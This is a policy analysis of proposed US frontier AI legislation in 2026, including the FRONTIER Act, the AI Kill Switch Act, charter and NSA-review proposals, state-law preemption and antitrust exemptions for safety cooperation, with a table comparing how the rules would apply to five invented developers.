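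The delay would be more dangerous for a company with one product. A startup that spends $3 million a month would spend $4.5 million during a 45-day order and might lose customers, while OpenAI or Google could keep selling older models. Anthropic's draft gives developers more protection, because the government would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. But a court hearing might take too long if a model were about to cause a disaster.

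Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. In a case like the government's June 2026 restriction of two Anthropic models, the developer would receive written reasons and could ask for a hearing. This could especially help a small company with no White House contacts. But officials might avoid having to use an emergency order by citing a different national security concern.

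An emergency order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. It could therefore stop a developer from publishing more copies of an open-weight model, but could not remove copies already in use.

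### Preemption and the November rewrite

The July bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It doesn't name any state law, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the bill's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children from it and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

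At the December panel, Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit came from the June draft. The July bill's ban covers fewer kinds of state law but has no end date.

This part of the bill could widen the coverage gap. Its ban on state rules applies to every AI developer, while the federal duties begin only at 10^26 operations. If a state wanted to require an outside audit of an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations because the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the bill would prevent it from doing so without giving the federal government the power to require the audit instead.

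The bill also leaves out the June draft's protections for employees who report dangers. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that employees could use the confidential reporting system but would have no new protection against being fired. California's own protections might survive because they do not clearly fall within any of the three areas.

Outside groups generally preferred the July bill to the June draft. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and stronger audits but wanted some changes.

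The tech industry's argument for preemption is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated in 2025 that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this would come from higher tax revenue, because CCIA assumes that companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and is poor evidence for the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most state laws on the use of AI in place.

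At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent state rules can be especially costly for small businesses, and that some might leave states where compliance is too difficult. He cited laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the information they can collect to do so. This is a real problem for small websites, but the July bill would not solve it, because it lets states keep their child-safety laws. Nearly all the savings from the bill's preemption of state law would go to developers of very large models.

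On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill. It would set a federal floor, overriding state laws that gave the public less protection while preserving those that gave more. According to Politico's reporting, as summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to develop their own successors largely without people.

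A federal floor could let states cover smaller developers whose models are dangerous, if the final text counts such laws as more protective. Large developers would lose some of the convenience of a single set of rules. Startups that don't train models would notice little difference, since neither the federal bill nor the three state laws cover them.

Obernolte had not signed on to the rewrite when Politico reported on it, and Trahan was prepared to advance it without him. Her office had not released the full text by 29 November. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

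The Democrats will then have majorities in both houses, which could help Trahan's version, but President Trump could still veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because of divided government. Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

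### Kill switches, charters and mandatory reviews

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, supports the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

The bill uses cost and revenue tests to decide which companies to cover. Like the financial tests in SB 1047 and SB 53, these would protect startups but could miss a capable model that was cheap to train, such as DeepSeek-V3.

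The government would also have to wait for an incident before ordering a shutdown, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act beforehand. Congress would have to make the two bills compatible, because the FRONTIER Act would forbid other officials from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophe unless a law expressly refers to the Act's emergency powers.

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a charter framework that would also cover small companies. This would close much of the gap that a size threshold leaves, but it would bring back the fixed-cost problem. If a charter took $200,000 in legal fees to obtain, for example, a company with $1 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on the fees, while Google would spend a negligible share of its revenue.

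The effect on competition would also depend on how easily officials could refuse a charter. American banks need a charter to open, and Stigler's evidence on banking shows that officials can use their powers to keep new firms out. A charter would harm competition less if any company could get one by accepting a few clear duties than if officials could refuse it because they thought the market already had enough AI companies.

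Gottheimer's American AI Security Act is the proposal closest to licensing. He introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to it for 30 days, and the government could extend that period by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations.

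If officials missed their deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect a small company from the endless queue that Sacks fears. But a startup with expenses of $3 million a month would still spend $6 million during a 60-day review, so a separate exemption or a faster process for small developers might be worthwhile.

Another of Gottheimer's bills, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It would not set safety requirements for those models. A startup that had built its product on Kimi K3 would have to switch models to sell to the government, and that could help Nvidia as well as companies with closed models.

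### The September appeals and the cartel charge

The bills in Congress would make companies follow safety rules, but most would not require them to slow down together. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI called for binding national rules that month in *The AI Policy Window Is Open*.

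These appeals raise different questions about competition. Congress can require every frontier developer to run the same tests without any agreement among the companies. Coordination on the pace of progress might require competitors to agree to delay new products, much as members of a cartel agree to produce less or charge more than they would if they competed.

A commentator in The American Conservative argued against Amodei that AI companies can benefit from cutting development spending together. Suppose two companies each earn $20 billion a year and spend $10 billion of it on developing new models. If only one halves its spending, it may lose customers to the other. If both do, each can keep most of its customers and save $5 billion.

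The safety case for a slowdown starts from the same situation. A company that wants more time for testing may fear that its rivals will release their models first, so it will slow down only if they do too. Because both a cautious company and a greedy one would want such an agreement, its existence is weak evidence of either motive.

Amodei usually replies that Anthropic favours proposals that help smaller competitors. That reply is partly persuasive here, because slowing frontier development would give rivals a chance to catch up. Going by AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, a six-month pause could eliminate most or all of the leading companies' advantage over them. Ordinary cartels have the same weakness, because outsiders can take customers from the members.

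The charge would be much stronger if the slowdown came with restrictions on outsiders. Hot Air's commentator believed Amodei's proposals would keep foreign models out of the American market. If they did, OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down without losing many American customers to Moonshot or Z.ai. But a slowdown that did not apply to Chinese companies might not make people much safer, because those companies could release equally dangerous models a few months later. Amodei calls for global cooperation to try to solve this problem, although Chinese companies would have to agree.

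The public can check a safety agreement for some signs of a cartel. The agreement should list the tests or safeguards a company needs before it can resume work, and should end when the companies have met those conditions. There is no reason for it to cover prices, salaries or the division of customers. If it simply fixed each company's spending on new models, the public would have more reason to be suspicious.

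The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development by law until Congress had established a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. Companies would not need a private agreement to slow down, but the leading ones could still save money during the pause. The details would matter just as much, including whether smaller developers could keep working and what the agency had to do before the pause ended.

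### An antitrust exemption for safety cooperation

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Companies can legally share much information about safety, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do, but they would take a greater legal risk if they agreed to delay their next models. One proposal is an antitrust exemption for cooperation on safety. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not include one.

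The exemption's effect on competition would depend on what counted as safety cooperation. Letting companies warn each other about security flaws would do little harm, because customers would benefit and the companies would still compete, but letting them make agreements about release dates would be riskier. Congress could limit the danger by requiring companies to file their agreements with antitrust officials and by letting the exemption expire after a year or two.

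Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has criticised the proposal. Cohere is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so it would have reason to object if larger rivals met to make rules that it later had to follow. Letting every developer join the talks would help, although a small company may not have anyone to send. Gomez has a commercial interest, as do the executives who would benefit from an exemption.

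The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed giving companies the exemption if they regularly released open-weight models. Startups could use and adapt the models, so the companies' cooperation would be less likely to leave customers with a few expensive products. This condition would address the entrenchment claim more directly than a promise to behave competitively, because anyone could check whether a company had published its weights.

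The value of the trade would depend on when companies released their models. If they published their best models immediately, attackers would get the same access as startups, and the companies could never recall the copies. If they waited a year, other open-weight models would probably have overtaken theirs, and the releases would add little competition. A delay of a few months would be a compromise, but it would make sense only for models that had passed tests with their safeguards removed. A safety agreement should not require a company to publish a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

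### Five developers under six sets of rules

The table compares how the FRONTIER Act and the existing rules would apply to five invented developers. Both closed laboratories train models using more than 10^26 operations. One earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI in the past three years, and the other earns $300 million and has spent $1.5 billion. The two open-weight developers have never trained models larger than those listed, and the startup uses little computing of its own. All five do business in the EU and the United States.

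| Rules and status | Closed lab earning $20 billion | Closed lab earning $300 million | Rich company releasing weights at 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Foreign open-weight lab at 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Startup fine-tuning an open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (model rules in force) | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Copyright policy and training summary | Usually none as a model developer |
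| California (in force) | Full duties | Basic duties | None | None | None |
| New York (passed; main duties from January 2027) | Full duties | Basic duties | None | None | None |
| Illinois (passed; main duties from January 2027) | Full duties, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Basic duties | None | None | None |
| White House framework (voluntary) | Review if the model is capable enough | Review if the model is capable enough | Exempt | Exempt | Unlikely to qualify |
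| FRONTIER Act, July text (**proposed only**) | Very large tier | Large tier | None | None | None |

The EU entry for the foreign laboratory assumes that its licence qualifies for the open-source exemption. The Commission could still impose systemic-risk duties on the laboratory if its model were capable enough. The startup might also have duties because of what its product does, such as those under the EU's rules for hiring software, which apply from December 2027.

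Trahan's rewrite would let stronger state rules continue alongside the federal ones. But the current laws in California, New York and Illinois all start at 10^26 operations, so they would still not cover either open-weight developer.
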